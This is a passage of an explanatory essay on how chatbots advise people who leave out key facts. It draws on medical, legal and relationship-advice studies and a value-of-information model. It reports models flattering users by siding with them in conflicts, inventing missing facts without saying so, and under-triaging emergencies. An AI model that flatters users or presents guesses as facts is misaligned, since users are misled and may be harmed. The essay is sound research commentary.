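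Among the 940 silent people, 95.7% would answer no and take ibuprofen, which is worth +1. The other 4.3% would answer yes and rest, which is worth 0. The average is +0.96, which is 0.43 higher than the +0.53 without the question. If the time and patience needed to read and answer it take away 0.1, asking still leaves people 0.33 better off on average.

The table shows how this changes with the share of people on a blood thinner who mention it unprompted.

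| Mention it unprompted | Share on a blood thinner among the silent | Expected value of ibuprofen | Best advice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +1.00 | Ibuprofen | 0 |
| 60% | 4.3% | +0.53 | Ibuprofen | 0.43 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0 | Either | 0.91 |
| 0% | 10% | −0.10 | Rest | 0.90 |

When 60% of people on a blood thinner mention it, the question protects the other 40 from a dangerous drug. When nobody mentions it, the question is even more valuable, because it lets 900 people take a painkiller that the chatbot would otherwise have advised against. If the burden of asking is set at 0.1, asking is worthwhile unless more than about 91% of people on a blood thinner would have mentioned it anyway. The decision to ask therefore doesn't require a precise estimate of how often people leave it out.

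These figures assume that everyone answers correctly. Some people don't realise that one of their tablets is a blood thinner. If 8 of the 40 wrongly answer no, the question is worth 0.34 instead of 0.43.

A question is a waste of time if the answer wouldn't change the advice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that pick questions by how much uncertainty they remove, because that uncertainty may be irrelevant to the task. By the standard measure, asking the 940 people which knee hurts removes about four times as much uncertainty as asking whether they take blood thinners, since the answer could easily be either knee, but nearly everyone will say they don't take blood thinners. But the advice is the same for both knees, so knowing which one hurts doesn't improve it.

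Answering straight away may also be better if the user can easily correct a mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the method often calculated that asking first had no benefit. This makes sense for someone who asks who won the World Cup and gets the men's result instead of the women's, because they will notice and say so. The simulated user could likewise check the answer against the intended question. The person with the sore knee can't correct the chatbot, because nothing about its answer looks wrong to them.

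### What more general knowledge can do

Even a chatbot that knew all of pharmacology couldn't do better than 0.53 for the silent group without asking or looking something up, because all 940 people send it the same message. A much weaker chatbot that knows about this one interaction and asks about it gets 0.86, even after the deduction for asking.

However, a knowledgeable advisor is better at guessing what is likely to be missing. The bleeding-prevention review notes that older adults often take painkillers like ibuprofen because osteoarthritis is common among them, and that about two-thirds of people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that doctors often treat with blood thinners, are over 75. If someone with a sore knee mentions that they are 78, an advisor that knows this should raise its estimate of the chance that they take a blood thinner. If the estimate rises from 4.3%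 to 20%, the expected value of ibuprofen falls to −1.2, and the advisor should no longer recommend it without asking.

General knowledge also helps an advisor find advice that is safe whatever the missing fact turns out to be. Patient.info's *Can I take Warfarin and Ibuprofen together?* tells people on the blood thinner warfarin to avoid ibuprofen unless their doctor says otherwise, and describes paracetamol as usually a much safer choice. Suppose paracetamol is worth 0.9 in the model, whether or not someone takes a blood thinner. Recommending it is then much better than recommending ibuprofen without asking. Asking about blood thinners is now worth slightly less than 0.1, because it can at most move someone from a good painkiller to a marginally better one. The chatbot should therefore recommend paracetamol without asking. Paracetamol has its own risks, for example for people with liver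 disease, so this solves the problem of one missing fact but may raise another.

### Limits of the model

The model treats the payoffs as known, but nobody can say exactly how many days of knee pain are as bad as a small chance of a serious bleed, and people would disagree. If ibuprofen were worth −25 instead of −10 to someone on a blood thinner, its expected value for the silent group would be about −0.11, and the chatbot should recommend rest. Dong and colleagues chose the payoffs in their experiments themselves, making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal guessing game. For someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, most of the difficulty would be in choosing these numbers.

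In the model, the chatbot also has the right probabilities. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities, and the estimates were reasonably well calibrated for guessing animals but less so for diagnosis. Their method still matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a test with a very heavy penalty for each question, the language models using their method still asked questions and scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0.

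Real cases usually have many missing facts. Suppose twenty facts, such as a stomach ulcer or kidney disease, would each make ibuprofen worth −10, and each independently applies to 1% of the people who send the bare question. About 18% of them have at least one, so the best advice without asking is to rest. Ruling out a single fact lowers this only to about 17%, still well above 9.1%. No single question would change the advice, so each one appears to be worth nothing.

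The methods of Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both look only one question ahead, so they can have this problem. Even with a penalty of just 0.02 per question, such a method would ask none of the twenty questions if each could cover only one fact, although asking all of them would gain 0.82 for a total penalty of 0.40. A broad question about the person's medicines and health conditions avoids the problem, provided they answer it fully.

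Finally, the calculation can only put a value on questions someone has thought of. Dong and colleagues gave their models a fixed set of questions, and in the diagnosis task a list of 15 diseases, but nobody can write a complete list for most personal decisions. Suppose someone asks whether to resign this month. The chatbot asks about their savings, their notice period and whether they have another job lined up. The person has worked there for 23 months and will lose their company pension if they leave before two years, but neither of them thinks of it. The chatbot could ask whether anything else might matter, but it can't calculate what that question is worth without some idea of what the answer might be.

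## What goes wrong when people describe their own problems to a chatbot?

In the ibuprofen model, people either mention the blood thinner or don't, and they follow whatever advice they get. In real conversations, people also leave out symptoms they could easily have reported, ask about the wrong thing, or pass over a correct suggestion. Researchers have studied these problems most closely in medicine, but there is also evidence from law and personal conflicts.

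### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life, with conditions including a brain haemorrhage, pneumonia, gallstones and a common cold. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to.

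Participants read up to two scenarios each and imagined that the symptoms were their own. They then chose what to do and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once per scenario. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

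They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked the same two questions. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot, and chose the right action about as often.

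None of the groups did well. Across all four, people chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked how often the models mentioned a relevant condition at any point while talking to participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the whole scenario |
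|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

All three models did much worse in conversation, partly because participants gave them too little information. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to decide what to pass on. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those conversations, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but never did in the other nine.

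Missing facts probably don't explain the whole drop. When the researchers questioned the models directly, they asked for all the relevant conditions and counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants often asked narrower questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", that don't call for a list. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

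In the most alarming example, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A narrow view may not explain the difference, because both messages conveyed much the same facts. But the person asking could not tell this apart from a narrow view, because they see only one reply and cannot know that slightly different wording would have sent them to hospital.

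More of the loss came after a model had named a relevant condition. The models named one in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. At most, about half of the people who saw a right suggestion used it. They had little basis for choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

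Better questions from the chatbot would not automatically fix this second problem, because the person would still have to recognise the right suggestion. They might help indirectly, because with more information about the case, the chatbot would have less reason to offer several possibilities and leave the person to choose. Some participants coped well without medical training. A few steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one seems to have deliberately held back a detail to test the model's suggestions later.

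### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Companies and researchers often judge medical chatbots by their scores on licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions. The models mostly passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

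An exam question describes a patient unusually well because its writer knows the answer and includes the facts that point to it. A person describing their own symptoms has to choose which facts to mention without knowing the answer. Many of the participants went wrong at this step, which exams don't test.

Doctors take a history rather than leave that step to the patient. They ask about the symptoms, past illnesses and medicines that might matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a classic study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one eventually accepted. So most of the information needed for a diagnosis was available from the letter and the conversation, provided someone knew what to ask.

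Testing such conversations with simulated patients can give misleading results. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the participant, telling it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. They were also much too uniform. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

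Telling GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge probably affects the simulated patient's wording more than which symptoms it mentions. The model can summarise a page of symptoms well, and the instruction cannot easily remove its knowledge of which ones matter to doctors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their question-asking method with a language model playing the user, which is a reason for caution about the method.

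### Would newer models do better?

The trial has two obvious weaknesses. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario for £2.25.

It is hard to say which way the acting biased the results. Someone with a real and frightening headache has more reason to describe it carefully, and can answer questions about it that the scenario doesn't cover. But the participants had a written account of everything relevant, including a medical history. The person with the sore knee had no such account to remind them that they take a blood thinner. The scenarios also featured common conditions that people may recognise or easily find with a search engine, so the control group might have done worse on rarer ones.

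Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would benefit. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have tested newer chatbots on written cases, with mixed results.

The most worrying findings concern ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study also varied whether the patient's family and friends played the symptoms down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that when they did, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases rose by a factor of 11.7, mostly towards less urgent care. The estimate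 is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6), but even its lower end is a large effect. Patients do repeat such reassurance, and it can shift the advice even when they have left nothing out.

In other studies, however, some chatbots recognised every emergency but overstated the urgency of some other cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 messages about mental health, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases. It rated only 42.9% of the 112 messages correctly, but its errors were more often towards too much urgency, which is usually safer. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British pilot with ten cases, ChatGPT and Gemini missed none of the five emergencies and sometimes recommended more urgent care than the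 other patients needed.

This is good news about what the models can recognise, but it doesn't show that the problem from the Oxford trial has gone away. GPT-4o, which did poorly with the Oxford participants, also recognised all 28 urgent psychiatric cases. Researchers wrote the messages in these studies, so the studies didn't test whether patients would leave out an important symptom.

Even a well-written question can lack the details that safe advice depends on. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots in June and July 2026. Five clinicians rated the 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a majority judged 30 of them (11.9%) potentially unsafe. The usual reasons were incomplete information about medicines and advice about fluids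 that was not tailored enough to the patient. The chatbots could not have tailored the advice, because the questions contained no personal details and the researchers allowed no follow-up, but their answers could still have listed the details it depended on.

### When the user asks the wrong legal question

Patients can usually say where it hurts, even if they leave out something important, but people with a legal problem may not know what the problem is. They ask about the part they can see, such as a letter with a deadline on it. A chatbot that answers only that question can miss the decision they need to make.

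Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, examined this with 65 US court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence. They rewrote the facts of each case as a first-person account, added three requests for help, and sent these to 23 chatbot models. By their count, 58.4% of the responses contained advice that courts reserve for lawyers. To judge the quality of the advice, which this figure doesn't measure, four practising lawyers each read ten conversations, covering immigration, personal injury and foreclosure (when a lender takes a home after missed mortgage payments).

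Lawyers in all three fields complained that the chatbots did not ask for facts needed for a sound analysis. One personal injury lawyer noted that chatbots didn't ask people in car accidents about neurological injuries. In this lawyer's experience, clients "just focus on broken bones" or whatever seems most serious to them. A client with a broken wrist and a week of headaches may not think of the headaches as part of the claim, and may settle for too little.

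In the test, homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale, the public auction of their home. Several chatbots, including recent ones like GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer thought the chatbots needed to establish the homeowner's finances first. Someone might qualify for an alternative to foreclosure, or use a delay to sell the house themselves at a better price. For someone with no prospect of either, halting the sale may achieve very little.

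Bankruptcy may be a correct answer to the question of how to stop the auction. The chatbots' view was narrow because they lacked information about what the homeowner needed and treated the question as a complete statement of the goal. The value-of-information method from the previous section would not correct this by itself, because an advisor that assumes the goal is to stop the auction could ask every worthwhile question about how to do so without asking whether the homeowner can afford to stay in the home.

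The immigration lawyer found that some lists of forms omitted ones needed for a complete application, so the authorities might reject or deny it. The lawyers also objected that even accurate accounts of the law ignored how risky it had become to deal with the authorities. This is an example of the narrowness in time described earlier, since a practicing lawyer would know about such changes from recent cases.

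But asking for more facts can also put the user at risk. One chatbot offered to fill out a form and asked whether the user had overstayed a visa, been arrested or been removed from the country before. A lawyer might need to know all of this, but the immigration lawyer thought the chatbot should not have asked, because the confidentiality rules that protect what clients tell their lawyers do not cover what people tell a chatbot. In the ibuprofen model, questions only took up the user's time and patience, but answering could harm an undocumented migrant if the information reached the wrong people.

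A referral to a lawyer would help, because the lawyer would ask some of the questions the chatbot didn't. Escher and colleagues found some kind of referral in 81.0% of responses, but the rate fell between the first and second messages for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points. People who keep talking to a chatbot may develop more detailed plans and get fewer reminders to show them to anyone.

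Forty conversations and four lawyers are a small basis for general conclusions, and some of the conversations used old, weak models. The test was also a little unfair to chatbots that asked questions, because the simulated client sent the next scripted request regardless of the chatbot's reply. Lawyers also have an interest in the matter, and Escher and colleagues acknowledge research showing that complaints about unlicensed practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers. The audit doesn't compare chatbots with having no legal help at all, which is the alternative for many people. Most of these objections don't undermine the foreclosure criticism, however, because anyone can see that the homeowner's finances bear on whether to fight the sale.

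### Hearing only one side of a conflict

When a chatbot advises someone on a quarrel, it gets only that person's account. It may also be inclined to take that person's side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this tendency in 11 language models. For part of the study, they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

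The Reddit readers and the models read the same post, which gave only the writer's side, so a narrow view cannot explain why they reached opposite conclusions. The readers may have been wrong, since the other party could have told them something that changed their minds, but the models had no extra information that justified being kinder to the writer.

Letting each party to a conflict ask the chatbot also exposes the bias. *When the market asks no price* describes a test called ELEPHANT in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Sometimes both people in a quarrel have a point, but if each can get the chatbot's backing just by asking, neither can learn much from its support about who was right.

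Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum in which readers had blamed the writer. They read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either support or criticise the user.

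People who got the agreeable advice felt more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the real ones. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. The effect was stronger among those who considered the advisor objective.

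An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests one way this may work. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, so a user who has told the story from their own side gets little reason to think about anyone else's. In the live conversations, people also rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

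In the live experiment, the percentages compare a chatbot that always agrees with one that always objects, because the researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Results for a balanced advisor would probably fall somewhere in between. Neither version could tell who had been at fault, so the critical one must sometimes have blamed people who had done nothing wrong. In the experiments, people reported their intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

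Anthropic's 2026 findings on relationship conversations show that the tendency has not disappeared in models released since Cheng and colleagues did their testing in 2025.

### When the partner may be violent

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend gets angry whenever she sees her friends, and asks how to handle it. The chatbot suggests calmly telling him that she will keep seeing them. A counsellor might give many couples the same advice, but if the boyfriend is violent and she hasn't said so, following it could get her hurt.

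For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups on vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence, with ten professionals and ten members of the public. One public health professional warned that announcing new boundaries to an abusive partner can trigger further abuse. Experts on partner violence added that a safety plan, which sets out how someone will protect themselves or get away, always comes first, and that leaving it out is harmful.

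The groups also watched a chatbot answer the question "can a toxic partner be nice for a long period of time?" It replied that toxic relationships can change if both partners are equally committed, and recommended open communication and honesty. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals and people who had experienced abuse both reacted strongly. Someone who writes "toxic" may mean "abusive", and the participants thought the chatbot should have asked about this, or at least acknowledged that toxic behaviour can range from unpleasant to dangerous.

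People may not mention violence at home because they are ashamed or afraid, or because they don't think of it as violence. One nurse in the focus groups doubted that her clients would know how to phrase a question that gets a proper answer. She said health workers raise the subject themselves at annual check-ups, when the patient is alone and safe. With a chatbot, the user usually has to bring it up, and the chatbot cannot see who else is in the room.

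The focus groups collected expert judgement and personal experience, but did not measure how often such advice leads to injury. The researchers asked participants to think of negative consequences, and the chatbots shown used older models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5). The people with lived experience were more positive about chatbots than the professionals were. They valued easy access to information for people who have no health insurance or find it exhausting to talk to others.

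The obvious remedy for sycophancy is to train a chatbot to speak up for the absent party, which would encourage users to consider how their partner feels and what they could do differently. For someone whose partner hits them, this could be worse than flattery, because many victims already blame themselves. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to apologise and repair a relationship as a good outcome, which makes sense for the mild conflicts they studied but not necessarily for violent ones.

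The same message about an angry boyfriend could come from either kind of relationship, so the chatbot can't solve this by siding more with the user or with the partner. It could ask what happens when he gets angry. It could also add to its advice about boundaries that anyone afraid of how their partner will react should not confront them, and should talk to a domestic violence service first. That warning could reach a woman who knows she is afraid but would never describe herself as abused.

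## Can the advisor notice what it does not know and find it out?

Before a chatbot can ask the woman what happens when her boyfriend gets angry, it has to recognise that her message leaves this out. It can then tell her that its advice depends on the answer, and try to get that answer from her. A chatbot can do one of these things without the others, for example by recognising a gap but advising anyway, or by admitting that it lacks information without working out what to ask.

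Some of the most detailed recent tests of these abilities come from law, because a court's judgment shows which facts decided the case.

### How chatbots answer when a fact is missing

In one of two small pilot studies in *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. Writing from memory as if they were the plaintiff, the students then asked a legal assistant whether their claims would succeed. Each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had picked out the key detail for each. The law students conveyed 86.6% of these details and the others 68.1%, although the two groups' messages were nearly the same length. Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 79 contained neither detail and 97 only one. The law students left out at least one detail in 83 of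 their 400.

Each group had only eight students, and they were trying to remember a stranger's case. People know their own disputes better, but they don't read a court's summary of the facts first.

The researchers then gave incomplete messages to three models and had another model sort the replies.

| Reply to an incomplete message | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the information was insufficient | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
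| Gave general advice that covered the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

One message described a feud between two farmers. A woman's sheep had eaten the writer's crops, and the writer had taken one of the sheep in revenge. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later, the woman took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the writer's field, and the writer asked if they could sue her for 4,500 yuan. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the writer "absolutely" could, although the document might have given her the cornstalks. Unlike the ibuprofen question, which contained no hint of a blood thinner, this message mentioned the document, but the model still didn't treat its contents as information it needed.

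Zhang, Li and colleagues rank replies that openly say information is missing as the most responsible. But advice that covers the possibilities can be just as useful. For example, when a worker who was owed wages didn't make clear whether his employer was the boss or a foreman, one model explained who would have to pay in each case. If such replies also count, the three models addressed the missing information 31.6% to 40.5% of the time, so most people still got an answer that didn't address it.

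### Noticing the gap

For their main test, Zhang, Li and colleagues built two consultations from each of 432 court judgments, one complete and one without the facts that the verdict depended on. They instructed ten models to predict the verdict if they had enough information and to ask a question if they didn't. In a separate test, the models had to ask, and had two attempts to ask a useful question. The table gives the results for the three models that noticed gaps best. Its last three columns show how well their predictions matched the court's verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

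| Model | Recognised an incomplete case | Recognised a complete case | Asked a useful question | Match with incomplete facts | Match after asking | Match with complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 61.3% | 74.2% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.0% | 60.9% | 73.4% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 61.6% | 68.9% | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

With these instructions, the models noticed most of the gaps but also reported some that weren't there. Claude Opus 5 asked for more information in 83.6% of the incomplete cases and 38.7% of the complete ones. It was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to ask when something was missing, so a request is fairly weak evidence of a gap. When the model went ahead without asking, an important fact was still missing about one time in five. That figure reflects a test in which half of the cases were incomplete,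 and it would be higher if more people left things out.

In the pilot study, by contrast, models given no special instructions rarely told the user that anything was missing. The two experiments used different consultations and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that models often overlook gaps they could have recognised if told to look.

Recognising that something is missing is easier than identifying it. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests this with 58 US legal questions and 144 versions of them that lack a legally important element, as annotated by practising lawyers. The median of ten leading models identified only 44% of the missing elements.

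### Saying so

In *InsufficiencyBench*, some models hedged whether or not anything was missing, and others invented the missing facts and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

If a chatbot ends every reply with "this depends on your circumstances", the caveat is always true, but readers learn nothing about their own case from it, because it would appear whatever their circumstances were. By Goldman's test for agreeing experts, it is as uninformative as the support of a guru's followers, who would agree with whatever he said. Readers also learn to skip the caveat, even when it matters.

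Stating a level of confidence is more informative but leaves out the reason for the doubt. In the ibuprofen model, a chatbot could truthfully tell the silent group that it was 95.7% sure the tablets were safe for them. They could not tell whether the other 4.3% was unpredictable bad luck or something they could settle by checking the medicines in their bathroom cabinet. If the chatbot instead said "Safe for most people, but not if you take a blood thinner," they would know what to check. The chatbot can only give such a warning about gaps it has identified. For other gaps, a lower confidence figure may be the only honest signal it can give.

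A chatbot could also decline to answer. That protects the 40 people on a blood thinner, but the other 900 get no advice about their sore knees. Declining makes most sense when a wrong answer would do serious harm and neither asking the user a question nor giving a conditional answer would help, for example because the user can't find out the missing fact.

Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also doesn't want Claude to give vague answers out of needless caution. Claude can meet both aims if it can tell which questions call for a qualification, but the models in *InsufficiencyBench* could not reliably do this.

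### Asking for the right thing

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests the simplest form of asking. It gives a model a reasoning problem that the model could solve if it knew the value of one more variable, and checks whether it can pick out the one question it needs to ask. For example, if someone wants to know how long a drive will take but gives only the distance, the model has to ask about the speed. Such a problem has a definite right question, which the model can find by working backwards from the goal, but a person with a sore knee or a failing marriage doesn't provide a list of variables to work through.

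In *LexPilot*, even the best model failed to ask a single useful question in 25.8% of the incomplete cases. The standard was lenient, since a model needed only one relevant and answerable question in two attempts. Models did best when the missing fact concerned who was liable or who owned something, and worst when it concerned a sum of money. The researchers suggest that amounts are harder because the relevant figures may be scattered across a case. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for Chinese law, noticed gaps better than all five of the large open models tested, but was worse than most of the general models at asking about them.

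Eight of the ten models predicted verdicts better when they could ask a simulated client up to three questions than when they had only the incomplete facts. The gains were modest. Asking questions gave Claude Opus 5 about 40% of the gain it got from having the complete facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 26%.

The models gave worse advice after a badly aimed question than after no question. Claude Opus 5's match with the court rose from 0.43 to 0.56 after questions that brought out the decisive facts, and fell to 0.39 after questions that didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern. In the value-of-information model, a pointless question wastes the user's time but can't make an ideal reasoner's advice worse, because the reasoner can ignore the answer. The irrelevant details may have distracted these models, or the models may have treated a case as settled once they had asked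 about it, but the experiment doesn't show which.

*PLawBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses in 183 low-scoring replies to members of the public with legal problems. Models often failed to follow up on evidence the person would need to prove their claim, and Gemini 3.0 often asked questions with little legal basis.

The client in the LexPilot experiment was another language model, told to answer from the case facts and reveal only what each question called for. When experts tested it, it answered 94.4% of direct factual questions adequately. Real clients forget, misunderstand and get impatient, so the gains from asking may be smaller with them. But a real person might respond to a vague question by telling the whole story, which this client was told not to do.

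The best-known test in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 scenarios. A language model grades the replies against some 48,000 criteria, and its grades match doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades match one another. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that one of the seven themes is context seeking, which covers noticing that important clinical details are missing and asking for them.

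This makes asking part of what counts as a good medical answer, which a licensing exam doesn't do. But a model can do well overall while doing badly on one of seven themes, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether it asks. A combined score for detecting missing information and asking for it also can't show which of the two went wrong. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better than its predecessors at asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so even a small improvement would matter, but this is the developer's own assessment of its product. It would be more convincing alongside evidence that patients answered the questions and got better advice as a result.

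### When the facts are not enough

A chatbot can gather nearly all the facts of a case and still give bad advice. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients and then write a legal memo. The 461 cases came from Chinese and US court opinions. For each case, legal experts recorded what the client believed and what the court had found. The simulated client answered from those beliefs, and a panel of language models compared the interview and the memo with both accounts.

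In one session, a client believed that an employer had underpaid them by withholding performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, and its memo covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it resolved none of the legal issues. The model had accepted the client's theory that this was a case of unpaid wages without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled the client to performance pay, whether the entry on the pay slip was a promise to pay, or whether a related company that later employed the client was a separate employer.

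The researchers chose this extreme case as an illustration. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 77.0% of the facts and resolved 34.7% of the issues. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, covered 83.7% and resolved 54.1%, but asked only 57.6% of the questions the experts considered necessary. Models can cover many facts without asking good questions because clients volunteer a lot of what they know. But clients volunteer what fits their own view of the dispute, so a lawyer has to ask for the facts that would undermine it.

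The model's view was narrow, since it might well have dropped the wage claim if it had seen a contract with no bonus clause. But it could have asked about the contract and didn't, which was a failure of legal judgment. When an advisor can ask questions, low ability can keep its view narrow.

Models also filled gaps with guesses. In a dispute over an online report about a child, the client gave short, evasive answers about whether the photo had been masked and where the report came from. Kimi-K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated and the child as identifiable, though the client had established neither.

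Zhang, Shi and colleagues ran every case with four kinds of client. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Their performance dropped much less with clients who argued, perhaps because people also reveal information when they argue. A frightened or ashamed person is therefore likely to get worse advice than average, and the focus groups on partner violence described such people.

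### Why a model might answer instead of asking

Training offers one plausible explanation. Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their replies, and common ways of scoring favour a complete answer.

Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I would need to know more". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I would need to know more". Training on that score would teach it to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would earn −0.4 on average, and "I would need to know more" would be the better answer. Ordinary exams use the first scoring rule, which does little harm when every question contains all the information needed to answer it.

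Scoring single replies also tends to favor answers over questions, because a question to the user looks like an unfinished answer and its benefit appears only after the user has replied. Someone comparing "yes, ibuprofen is fine, take it with food" with "do you take any other medicines?" may well prefer the first, because it answers what the user asked.

The person or model scoring the answers may have the same narrow view as the chatbot. If they see only the message about the knee, they can't tell that the advice is dangerous for this user. Training on such ratings would have rewarded the answers that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge rated safe only when it did not have the user's history.

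It is hard to know how much of the behaviour in the LexPilot pilot comes from these effects, since a model's behaviour also depends on its training text and instructions. Rewarding a model only for asking questions could teach it to ask about everything. It would be better to reward the outcome of the whole conversation, minus a penalty for each question. LexPilot comes close to this by checking whether the final prediction matches the court's verdict. Few medical or personal decisions have such a clear result to train on.

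### Memory, search and access to files

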